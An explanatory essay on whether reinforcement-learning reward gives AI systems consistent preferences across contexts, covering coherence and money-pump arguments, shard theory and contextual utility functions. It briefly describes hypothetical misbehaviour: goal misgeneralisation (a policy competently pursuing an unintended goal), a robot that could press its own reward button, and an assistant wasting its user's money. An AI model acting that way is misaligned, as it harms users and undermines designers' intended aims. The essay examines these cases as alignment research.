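# Does training on a single reward give an AI consistent preferences across contexts?

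## What it means for a trained policy to have consistent preferences

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring procedure returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and the video game Dota 2, and it is now a standard stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

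Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend, disagree about whether training on a single reward gives a system one set of preferences that it keeps in new situations. The idea is plausible because reward is a single number whatever the task, with higher always better, and consistent preferences similarly rank outcomes from worse to better on one scale. The answer matters because, if a system's preferences are stable, its behaviour in one situation helps predict its behaviour in another.

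### Reinforcement learning in outline

The system under training is the policy, a rule that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an episode. At each step, or only at the end, the policy receives a scalar reward, which is just a number. The return adds these numbers up, usually with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

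Training aims to raise the expected return, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, τ is an episode and R(τ) is its return. The average covers the starting situations that training supplies, the policy's random choices and chance events in the environment. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a family of methods for language models in which the algorithm samples episodes from the current policy, scores them, and then shifts θ so that actions with good scores become more probable and actions with bad scores less so. The score determines the direction and size of the shift but doesn't record why the action was good.

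For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and developers often treat the whole answer as one action with one reward. They usually set γ to 1, as Lambert notes, because they are interested in the finished answer. The dataset of prompts is the training distribution, meaning the situations that occur in training and how often each occurs. A situation that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average.

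Reward is often only part of the training objective. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the typical objective as expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. Many recent methods for training models to reason drop the penalty. Where developers keep it, the trained policy is a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the reference model.

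### Where the number comes from

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward in current language-model training: human feedback, automatic verification and graded rubrics.

With human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits these comparisons. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, sets the probability that people favour answer A over answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length among the things the score has to absorb, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison. He adds that human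 preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores can't represent such a cycle, so the policy trains on a more consistent ranking than people supplied. Because people only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices also don't directly show how a good answer to one prompt compares with a good answer to another.

Automatic checking is simpler. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model built for mathematics and search, the developers rewarded mathematical answers for being correct and code based on the fraction of tests it passed.

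A rubric extends the idea to tasks with no single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write between 7 and 20 weighted criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version, a second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The weights include 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the optional one scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. With a single criterion, the formula reduces to the automatic checker. The division makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics, so by choosing this formula, the designers also chose how success on one prompt trades off against success on another.

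Developers often combine several sources of reward. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training that uses mathematics, code, rubric and reward-model scores together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops the conventional reward model and has the policy network itself grade answers to hard-to-check tasks, using rubrics. The pipeline also trains more than ten specialist models separately, each with rewards suited to its field, and then trains one final model to match the specialists' output probabilities. "A single reward" is therefore an idealisation of how modern language models are trained. It is still the right place to start, because if one fixed reward does not produce consistent preferences, there is no obvious reason to expect a mix of rewards to do better.

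### Preferences as patterns of choice

The word "preference" has two uses in decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable than another, and they use that judgment to explain choices. Many economists instead define preference as the pattern of choice itself. The economists' definition is more practical for a trained policy, because anyone with access can count the policy's choices, while it is unclear whether the policy makes judgments. By this definition, a policy prefers A to B in a given context if it brings about A more often than B when it could bring about either. The context is all the circumstances of the choice, including the task, setting, wording and time.

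Choices must satisfy a short list of axioms from decision theory to be consistent, and three of those axioms matter most here.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Offered an apple and some bread, the policy fetches the apple more often, or the bread more often, or each equally often.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. A policy that prefers apple to bread and bread to cake also prefers apple to cake.
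- Independence: a preference survives when the same extra possibility is mixed into both options. A policy that prefers apple to bread also prefers a coin toss between apple and cake to a coin toss between bread and cake.

If a policy's choices define its preferences, those preferences are almost automatically complete, provided that the policy always picks something. Transitivity is a more demanding requirement. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apple to pear, pear to quince and quince to apple. They will pay a little for each swap until they have the fruit they started with and less money.

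Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In a version of the puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of them switch and choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. This switch violates independence because the same thing was removed from both options. Ordinary human choices are not perfectly consistent, so small inconsistencies in a machine's choices need not mean that it has no real preferences.

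A fourth axiom, continuity, requires that for any three options ranked from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a score for each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. The function is unique once a zero point and a unit are chosen. Its scores show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. For example, if a policy is indifferent between bread for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of apple and a 25% chance of cake, and cake has a utility of 0 and apple a utility of 1, then bread has a utility of 0.75.

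The theorem assumes preferences that already satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't show that training produces them. It also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. An apple in a kitchen and an apple in a garden can be one outcome or two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome holds that if the context of a choice affects an option, the option's description should include that effect. If this is applied without limit, every setting creates new outcomes, no two choices can conflict, and any behaviour maximises some utility function. To judge whether a policy is consistent across contexts, someone has to fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices.

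### Three grades of consistency

With the outcomes fixed, a policy can be more or less consistent. The weakest grade is local consistency, which means that the policy's choices on the training distribution fit one ranking of the outcomes. Developers can check this directly by giving the trained policy more situations of the kind it trained on, but local consistency doesn't imply anything about the policy's choices in other situations.

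General consistency means that the same ranking also governs choices among those outcomes in contexts that differ from those in training (distribution shift). When Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory in 1954 to choices without given probabilities, he needed a separate axiom for something very close to this, because a complete and transitive ordering of options does not guarantee it. Under his axiom, learning which state the world is in must not change how the agent ranks the outcomes.

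Fully consistent preferences require stable trade-offs as well as a stable ranking. A policy might rank apple above bread above cake everywhere, yet walk ten extra steps for an apple in one room and two hundred in the next. If its trade-offs were stable, it would give up one thing for another at the same rate wherever and whenever it had the choice. It would divide an hour between kitchen work and canteen work the same way whether it planned in the kitchen or the canteen, and it would not undo in the afternoon what it had worked for in the morning.

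Having consistent preferences is separate from being competent. *AI Agents Have Contextual Utility Functions* illustrates the difference with two agents that want ice cream. One gets ice cream in order to eat it, then leaves it uneaten because it no longer values eating it. The other wants ice cream throughout and has the means to get it, but fails because of a flaw in its decision process. Only the first agent has preferences that conflict over time. The two failures can look alike to an observer, so a low success rate is not reliable evidence of inconsistent preferences.

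A policy can also have consistent preferences without having the goal its designers intended. Suppose they rewarded a policy for fetching healthy food and it learned to fetch whatever has the fewest calories. In any room, it would choose an apple over bread and bread over cake, with stable trade-offs between them, but it would also choose a glass of water over a meal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that earned reward in training but was not the intended one. Such a policy is generally consistent, which is why it repeats its mistake across contexts.

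### Apple, bread and cake

Suppose an agent trains in a kitchen and a canteen. In the kitchen, it earns more reward for fetching the apple than for fetching the bread. In the canteen, it earns more for fetching the bread than for fetching the cake. After training, it reliably fetches the apple in the kitchen and the bread in the canteen. Someone then offers it a choice between cake and apple in a garden, where it has never been.

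We can't predict what the agent will fetch in the garden from its local consistency. Its two trained habits fit the ranking apple, bread, cake, but it never had to choose between the apple and the cake, and it never earned a reward in a garden, so fetching the cake there wouldn't contradict anything it did in training.

If the agent is generally consistent, one ranking of the three foods governs its choices everywhere. Since it chooses apple over bread in the kitchen and bread over cake in the canteen, that ranking must then put apple above cake by transitivity, so the agent should choose the apple when offered both.

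An agent with stable trade-offs would also choose the apple, and the strength of its preferences would stay the same across settings. If it would cross the kitchen for an apple when there is a cake at its feet, it should go just as far in the garden. If in the canteen it is indifferent between getting bread for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of apple and a 25% chance of cake, it should be indifferent between them on the lawn. Offering a simple choice between cake and apple can't test this, so a tester would have to vary distances, odds and delays.

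One trip to the garden would be weak evidence of the agent's preferences. An agent that chose at random there would fetch the apple half the time. An agent that fetched the cake might rank the foods differently outdoors, or it might be unable to recognise an apple in long grass, which is a matter of competence rather than preference. The garden trip also changes both the setting and the pair of foods. To test each change separately, a researcher could offer apple or bread in the garden, and cake or apple in the kitchen.

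There are three views on whether training on a single reward gives a system consistent preferences across contexts. The first is that training pushes the system toward general preferences, because choices that work against each other waste reward it could have gained. AI Impacts describes this pressure but leaves open how strong it is. The second, which *AI Agents Have Contextual Utility Functions* defends, is that training shapes choices only in the contexts it covers, so the system's preferences stay tied to context. The third is that the system's preferences depend mostly on what it had already learned from the text it was first trained on and from the order and content of its earlier training, and that the reward has little effect on whether they are consistent.

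## The case that reward training pushes toward general preferences

The idea that training pushes a system toward one set of preferences is older than today's language models. It comes from a prediction that any sufficiently capable AI will act as if it were maximising a utility function, because anything else is wasteful. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected AI systems to try to approximate "rational economic behavior". In his view, a system whose preferences fit no utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources and get nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a fuller version of the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

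### The coherence argument

In this debate, an agent is coherent if its choices fit some utility function. Yudkowsky's argument has three premises.

1. In some situations, an incoherent agent will do something that is worse, by its own standards, than another thing it could have done.
2. Strong and general optimisation removes such behaviour whenever the better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If a person can predict a particular incoherence in advance, a more capable system can find the better alternative cheaply.

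If all three are true, nobody will be able to name in advance an incoherence that leaves a highly optimised agent worse off, and people should predict the agent's behaviour as though it had one utility function. Optimisation here means any process that improves the agent, including reinforcement learning, natural selection, repairs by programmers and the agent's attempts to revise itself.

The conclusion is only that the agent will look coherent to people. Perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has. For example, an agent might say that a difficult mathematical statement has a 40% chance of being true. Asked how likely it is that the statement and a lemma that helps to prove it are both true, the agent might say 60%, because the lemma has shown it how a proof could go. The answers conflict, because two claims can't be more likely to both be true than one of them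 is alone. But the agent could have avoided the conflict only by thinking of the lemma without being shown it.

### Two money pumps

Money pumps support the first premise. A money pump is a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it poorer, like the circular fruit swaps described earlier. In an example Arbital adapts from Omohundro, an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a city it prefers. If it starts in Berkeley, after three rides it is back there and $150 poorer. If it also has a steady preference for keeping its money, it has done worse by its own standards than if it had stayed in Berkeley.

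Each of these habits is harmless by itself. Someone who only met the agent in Berkeley would see a traveller who likes San Francisco and can afford to go there. The loss appears only when the agent goes from one city to the next.

The other example uses a version of Allais's puzzle to show how violating independence can cost an agent money. The agent prefers a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but it also prefers a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with each probability divided by ten, so the two preferences together violate independence.

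To exploit this, an operator sets a switch to a 10% chance of $1 million, and the agent pays a cent to move it to a 9% chance of $5 million. The operator then rolls a ten-sided die that gives the agent a one in ten chance of getting to play. If it doesn't get to play, it wins nothing wherever the switch is. If it does, it now faces a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. If it had left the switch alone, it would have won the same prize in every case and kept the one or two cents it paid.

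These losses give an agent a reason to change, but a reason to change doesn't guarantee that anything will change it.

### Incoherence as a cost

The researcher Katja Grace defends a weaker claim that allows for this gap. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace argues that an incoherent agent does worse by its own standards, and that this creates a pressure toward coherence that other pressures may outweigh.

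Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought, which wastes $52 a year. If the program prefers its user to have more money and better access to the gym, it has a reason to stop making deals like this, and the natural way to stop is to weigh money against access at a constant rate.

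Grace also suggests that an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls would more likely settle on a price of twelve than acquire an exotic new desire. After such a repair, it would want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Similarly, a company that changes its chief executive every few weeks, with a new plan each time, achieves less than one that sticks to a single plan.

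An agent could come under pressure to become more coherent from its own efforts to revise itself, from the process that designs or selects it, or from competition with more coherent rivals. Reward training is a process of design and selection. Grace works out only the case of self-revision and expects the others to be similar. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, but it can't be overwhelming, because humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years.

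An agent's attempts to repair inconsistent preferences can also fail. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It is now indifferent between bananas, oranges and pears, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

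Grace's 2021 essay also concedes that an agent can be coherent even if its preferences vary by context. Suppose an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. It may regard a red ball on a Tuesday as a different and better thing, so nothing inside it pushes it to treat all days alike. The pressure would have to come from someone else. If an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change the AI. For a policy in training, that pressure would have to come from the reward.

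### The dispute over the theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) rejects the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examined the theorems and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do identify agents that will accept bets guaranteeing a loss, but they constrain an agent's beliefs about probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

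Money-pump arguments remain, but they rest on assumptions about how agents trade. EJT mainly disputes completeness, which doesn't follow from the fact that an agent always has to choose something. His test is to make one option slightly better. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes them prefer it. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with a dollar. EJT calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no single utility function describes them.

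A money pump first offers this agent a choice between taking the egg with a dollar and going on to a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. The agent may go on, because it doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album. It may then take the egg, because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and so end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has turned down the egg and dollar, it takes the album. EJT proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the trades on offer and its own later choices.

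In the comments on the essay, Charlie Steiner replied that an agent following this rule will start to look as if it has complete preferences, because each choice determines how it must treat similar options later. EJT agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but said it could take a very long time. Other commenters objected that people who use coherence arguments rarely claim that a theorem settles the matter. The taxi and switch examples still show real losses for agents that trade as described, but EJT's argument refutes the stronger claim that every agent without a utility function can suffer such losses.

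The rule also depends on memory. A chatbot with no record of what it turned down in earlier conversations could take the album in one conversation and the bare egg in the next without breaking the rule. Adding a dollar to the egg might not change how often it took either. Its choices would be orderly within each conversation but wouldn't reveal a stable trade-off across them.

### Does coherence rule anything out?

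The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objects that even if every advanced agent is coherent, we can't infer anything from this about what it will do, because any sequence of actions maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is maximising the function that assigns 1 to those exact twitches and 0 to everything else. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but they may have wanted to visit Paris.

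Grace has two answers. First, coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Second, an agent can look coherent from outside while its preferences conflict inside. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second couple have a reason to resolve their conflict, and when they do, they will probably drive off.

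Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that this answer needs an account of what preferences inside an agent are, and that Grace doesn't have one. When she says what might count as a preference, she describes behaviour, a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points run out, and one could prove theorems about the best way to keep them up. Real people have something a little like health points, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would have no idea where to begin.

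One response to Ngo was that a health-point scale would still greatly help in deciding which patients to treat first, and he agreed that it could be useful for that. Similarly, for someone who only wants to predict an AI's choices, a utility function that did so well in new settings would be useful whether or not anything inside the system corresponded to it.

Shah said his point was narrower. He accepts that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things has a reason to pursue them more consistently, but he denies that a system must care about anything just because it is intelligent. He and Grace ended up largely agreeing that pressure toward coherence can strengthen goals an agent already has, and that it probably has no effect on a system without goals.

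Another proposal deals with the twitching robot by restricting what counts as an outcome. Two outcomes count as different only if some process that might shape the agent would treat them differently. No realistic process would single out one exact sequence of twitches, so no permitted utility function can either. In training, this means that differences between outcomes count only if they affect the reward. If red balls earn the same reward every day, an agent that gives up more for them on Tuesdays is inconsistent. The restriction makes the claim that training pushes toward general preferences specific enough to be true or false, but it doesn't show that training will correct such an agent.

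### One goal in place of many habits

The coherence argument applies to agents regardless of how they were made. Another argument is specific to training and starts from how much a policy has to store. Twenty outcomes form 190 pairs, so a policy with a separate habit for each pair in each of 100 settings would need 19,000 habits. A policy that scored outcomes on one scale and planned ahead would need 20 scores, plus the machinery for planning.

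In a narrow environment, habits work better than planning, which is slow and often unnecessary. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic well without a goal. But if training keeps putting the policy in unfamiliar situations, the policy can't store enough habits to cover them all. It has to work out new behaviour, and for that it needs an aim. Any aim other than the reward will lose reward in some situations. Scarcity adds to the pressure, because an agent with barely enough fuel to finish its task will fail if it uses any of that fuel on something else. By repeatedly correcting these failures, training would move the policy toward a single goal that it pursues everywhere.

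Alignment researchers call the end point of this process a wrapper-mind, general problem-solving machinery attached to one fixed measure of value. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) argued against the idea, while its defenders support it with the argument from varied training. These defenders don't expect real training to produce a pure wrapper-mind, because training is never varied enough and may stop partway. Humans seem to have stopped partway too, since they can plan for situations they have never met but don't have one fixed goal.

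Critics reply that "varied enough" has no clear meaning apart from the result. If training produces a policy with several goals, a defender can always say that the training should have been more varied. A policy could also handle unfamiliar situations with one more habit, such as trying to get back to a familiar one. Alex Turner, who reads the training algorithm as the rival view does, holds that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become a goal.

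Goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, is compatible with general preferences, so the possibility of it does not count against this case.

Grace describes a possible alternative to a wrapper-mind: a machine built from a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. It would tidy quite reliably in the conditions its rules were built for, but there would be no reason to expect it to find new ways of tidying or to cope with an unfamiliar house. Nothing would push it to become more coherent unless one of its rules happened to make it revise itself. In 2022, Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to this than to a utility maximiser.

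David Silver and colleagues, in *Reward is enough* (2021), offer some indirect support for the wrapper-mind side. They hypothesise that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they belong and handle them without breaking them. It might even need the social skill to get children to make less mess. If reward produces general abilities like these, the policy already has most of the abilities it would need to pursue a single goal, which makes that goal easier to add. But the hypothesis is about abilities, and the same planning skill could serve one aim in the kitchen and a conflicting aim in the canteen.

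### What training can correct

All these arguments depend on the inference that if incoherence harms an agent, training will remove it. But a money pump leaves an agent worse off by the agent's own standards, while a training algorithm responds only to reward. If the gym program's reward depended on the number of memberships it arranged, it would waste its user's money indefinitely.

Whether reward training discourages the taxi rider's circular preferences depends on how long an episode lasts and what the reward measures. Suppose the rider is a policy in training, each episode lasts for one ride, and the policy earns 100 points for reaching the city it prefers to its current one, minus 50 for the fare. Riding earns 50 points and staying put earns nothing, so training strengthens the habit of riding in each of the three cities, which creates the circle. Now suppose an episode is long enough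 for three rides, and the reward depends only on the final city and the total fare. Riding the full circle back to Berkeley earns 150 points less than staying there. The three habits now reduce reward, so training can weaken them.

Even then, the policy has to stay put occasionally during training, or the algorithm never observes the better result. If developers took a chess program that had learned to protect its king and rewarded it only for exposing the king, the program might never change, because it would never make the move that earns the reward. The circle also has to appear often enough to affect training. If it appears in one episode in 10,000 and reduces the return by 150 points in that episode, it lowers the average return by 0.015 points, and random variation between episodes could easily hide a difference that small.

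In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky claims only that reinforcement would favour removing an incoherence if everything else is equal and removing it takes a reasonable amount of computation. He makes an exception for a process strong enough to produce an advanced agent but certain to overlook some particular form of incoherence. Training on many short, separate tasks is a plausible example, because a conflict between two tasks may never lower the reward on either. Yudkowsky adds that for the incoherence to last, the agent would also have to tolerate it, or it would remove it later. An agent that noticed it was paying for circular taxi rides might well remove the incoherence that caused them, but an agent that valued red balls more on Tuesdays would have no reason to change.

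The argument is therefore strongest when a single episode includes several contexts that draw on the same limited resource. An agent with one hour to fetch food from both the kitchen and the canteen loses reward if it spends minutes in one room that would have earned more in the other. If each room instead has its own episode and its own hour, the agent can value its time differently in each without losing reward.

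## The case that reward training leaves preferences tied to context

The opposing view starts from how a training algorithm updates a policy. The update rule makes actions more or less likely in the situations where the policy took them, and it contains no ranking of outcomes.

### The policy-gradient formula

A policy-gradient algorithm, the usual kind in reinforcement learning for language models, raises the expected return, J(θ), by estimating how it changes with each adjustable number in θ:

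∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

In the formula, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives action aₜ in situation sₜ, at step t of the episode. ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is a list of small adjustments, one for each number in θ, that would make this action more likely in this situation. Σₜ adds up the adjustments for every step. The return, R(τ), multiplies this sum, so a high return makes the episode's actions much more likely, a return of zero changes nothing, and a negative return makes them less likely. E averages the result over episodes produced by the current policy, and the algorithm then moves θ a short way in the resulting direction.

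The logarithm is there because the probability of an episode is a product of many probabilities, some from the policy and some from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The algorithm therefore uses only the actions, the situations and the return, and needs no model of the environment. Most versions also subtract a baseline from the return, so that actions with better results than usual become more likely and the others less likely.

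Suppose that in the kitchen, a policy fetches the apple with probability σ(k) and the bread otherwise, where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. At k = 0, the probability of fetching the apple is 50%. If the policy fetches the apple and earns a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises k by 1 − 0.5, to 0.5. The probability of fetching the apple then rises to 62%.

The effect on the same choice in the garden depends on how the policy is built. If the policy has a separate number for the garden, the probability there stays at 50%. If it uses k everywhere, the probability rises to 62% there too. If it adds a shared number to a separate number for each place, both the shared number and the kitchen's number rise by 0.5, which gives 73% in the kitchen and 62% in the garden. The reward and the formula are the same in all three cases. The algorithm computes each update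 only from situations the policy has met, but the update's effect on other situations depends on what the policy's network shares between them.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, built a general argument on this rule in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), though he limits it to policy-gradient methods. He claims that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal as their main aim, and that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it rather than measuring how good an outcome is.

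His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby or that the friends are good company. Few of these thoughts are about reward. Similarly, when a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations active in its network at the time, which concern recognising and gripping trash. If the robot later works out that its reward comes from a button someone presses, it has no habit of acting for the sake of reward. It also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually train the robot to press buttons instead of putting trash in the bin.

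Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If a policy earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in every episode, training favours reaching red objects exactly as much as earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that mainly try to do that.

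Certain algorithms provably find the policy with the highest possible return if the agent explores thoroughly. But a real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. An agent that leaves some actions untried, like the chess program that never exposed its king, never receives the rewards those actions would bring, so those rewards can't shape its habits.

Turner thinks habits can spread beyond the exact situations that produced them, because a network learns more easily in terms of concepts it already has. An agent that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

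### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, developed this picture into an account of where values come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement. Each influence is called a shard. On this theory, a trained policy is a collection of shards, and the situation determines which are active.

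The overview *Shard Theory* describes how shards might grow in a baby. A red lollipop lands on the baby's tongue by chance, and the sugar triggers a reinforcement event that strengthens the computations active just before. The baby is then more likely to reach for a red disc when it sees one. If crying sometimes brings a lollipop within reach, crying is reinforced too, and the two habits join into a larger one that operates in more situations. A shard can therefore start narrow and spread, but the situations it spreads to depend on what the learner happens to experience.

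Larger shards can plan, and they can conflict. The overview's example is a student who turns down a prestigious law school, despite the money, because they dislike their own egotism and expect the school to make it worse. This choice would be puzzling if the student had a fixed utility function, but it makes sense if they have several drives and can foresee which of them the school would strengthen. Drives that coordinate badly produce someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars.

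The overview presents shards as a way for a limited agent to hold a utility function. A full ranking of possible worlds is too big for any brain or network to store, so the agent would hold it in pieces, with one shard for each thing it values. If the shards coordinated perfectly, the agent would behave much as if it were maximising a blend of the things it values. But they would coordinate only in situations where they are active. Outside those situations, the overview describes the agent's policy as "completely undetermined". For example, an agent might have a shard for apples that is active in the kitchen and a shard for bread that is active in the canteen. Even if it had resolved every conflict between the two, it could still do anything in the garden, where neither is active.

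DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* uses shard theory to argue that intelligent systems are unlikely to maximise a single fixed utility function. Its evidence is mostly biological. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals to reproduce, yet mammals value these things for their own sake, and their choices don't fit one unchanging goal. A commenter replied that shards and growing coherence are compatible. An agent may resolve the conflicts it notices among its shards, the things it cares about, without wanting to become a maximiser everywhere, since that would mean giving up some of its present values. Others objected that such an agent could still build a successor with one fixed goal. That is possible, but the successor's consistency would come from its design, so it wouldn't be evidence that reward training produces consistent preferences.

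The overview says shard theory will probably turn out to be wrong, as most new research programmes do. The theory also relies heavily on human psychology, where reward is only one of many influences.

### Utility functions that depend on context

The essay that compared the two ice-cream agents states the contextual view formally. An ordinary utility function, u(outcome), gives each outcome one score. A contextual utility function, u(outcome, context), can give the same outcome different scores in different contexts. An ordinary function is the special case in which the context doesn't affect the score.

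The essay's next argument is that contextual functions far outnumber ordinary ones. With n outcomes, c contexts and m possible scores, there are mⁿ ordinary functions and mⁿᶜ contextual ones. Take three outcomes (apple, bread and cake), four contexts (kitchen, canteen, garden and street) and two scores (good and bad). An ordinary function gives each outcome one score, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. A contextual function gives each outcome a score in each context, twelve scores in all, so there are 2¹² = 4,096. Only 8 of these, or 1 in 512, give the same scores in every context. Real environments have far more contexts, and in this example each extra one multiplies the total by eight while the number of functions that don't vary with context stays at eight.

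Some of these functions describe the same preferences, because rating all three foods good and rating all three bad both express indifference. Counting rankings instead of scores leaves 7 possible rankings in each context and 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations across the four contexts. Only 7 of these, or 1 in 343, have the same ranking in every context, so consistent preferences are still rare after this correction.

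Training constrains a policy's scores only in the contexts where it takes place. If a policy has learned the same scores in the kitchen and the canteen, there are still 8² = 64 possible combinations of scores for the garden and the street, and only one uses the learned scores in both.

The essay also explains why success in training wouldn't show which kind of function a policy has. Suppose the best route to a reward runs through states A, B, C and D. One agent wants to reach D from the start and plans the route. Another wants B when it is in A, C when it is in B, and D when it is in C. Both take the same path and earn the same reward, so the algorithm doesn't favour either. In a state that neither has encountered, the planner should look for a way to D, but the other agent's behaviour is unpredictable.

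### Whether the count is evidence

We can infer how likely each kind of function is from how many there are only if training is roughly equally likely to produce any function. The essay assumes something like this when it treats a random policy as the starting point of training. But a network with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. Similar inputs pass through the same weights, so the network tends to treat them similarly even before training.

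The result depends heavily on the assumption of even sampling. In the example with four contexts, suppose that the kitchen's scores are random, and that each of the other three contexts has a 90% chance of copying them and otherwise gets fresh random scores. Fresh scores match by chance one time in eight, so each context matches with probability 0.9 + 0.1/8, or 0.9125. All three match with probability 0.9125³, or 76%, compared with 1 in 512 under even sampling, even though the number of possible functions is the same.

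A similar counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives 20 new pictures. There are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to label them, and only one is entirely correct. Yet trained networks label most new pictures correctly. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions two common arguments for expecting AI systems to seize power, gives the usual partial explanation that networks are biased toward simple patterns that fit many examples at once.

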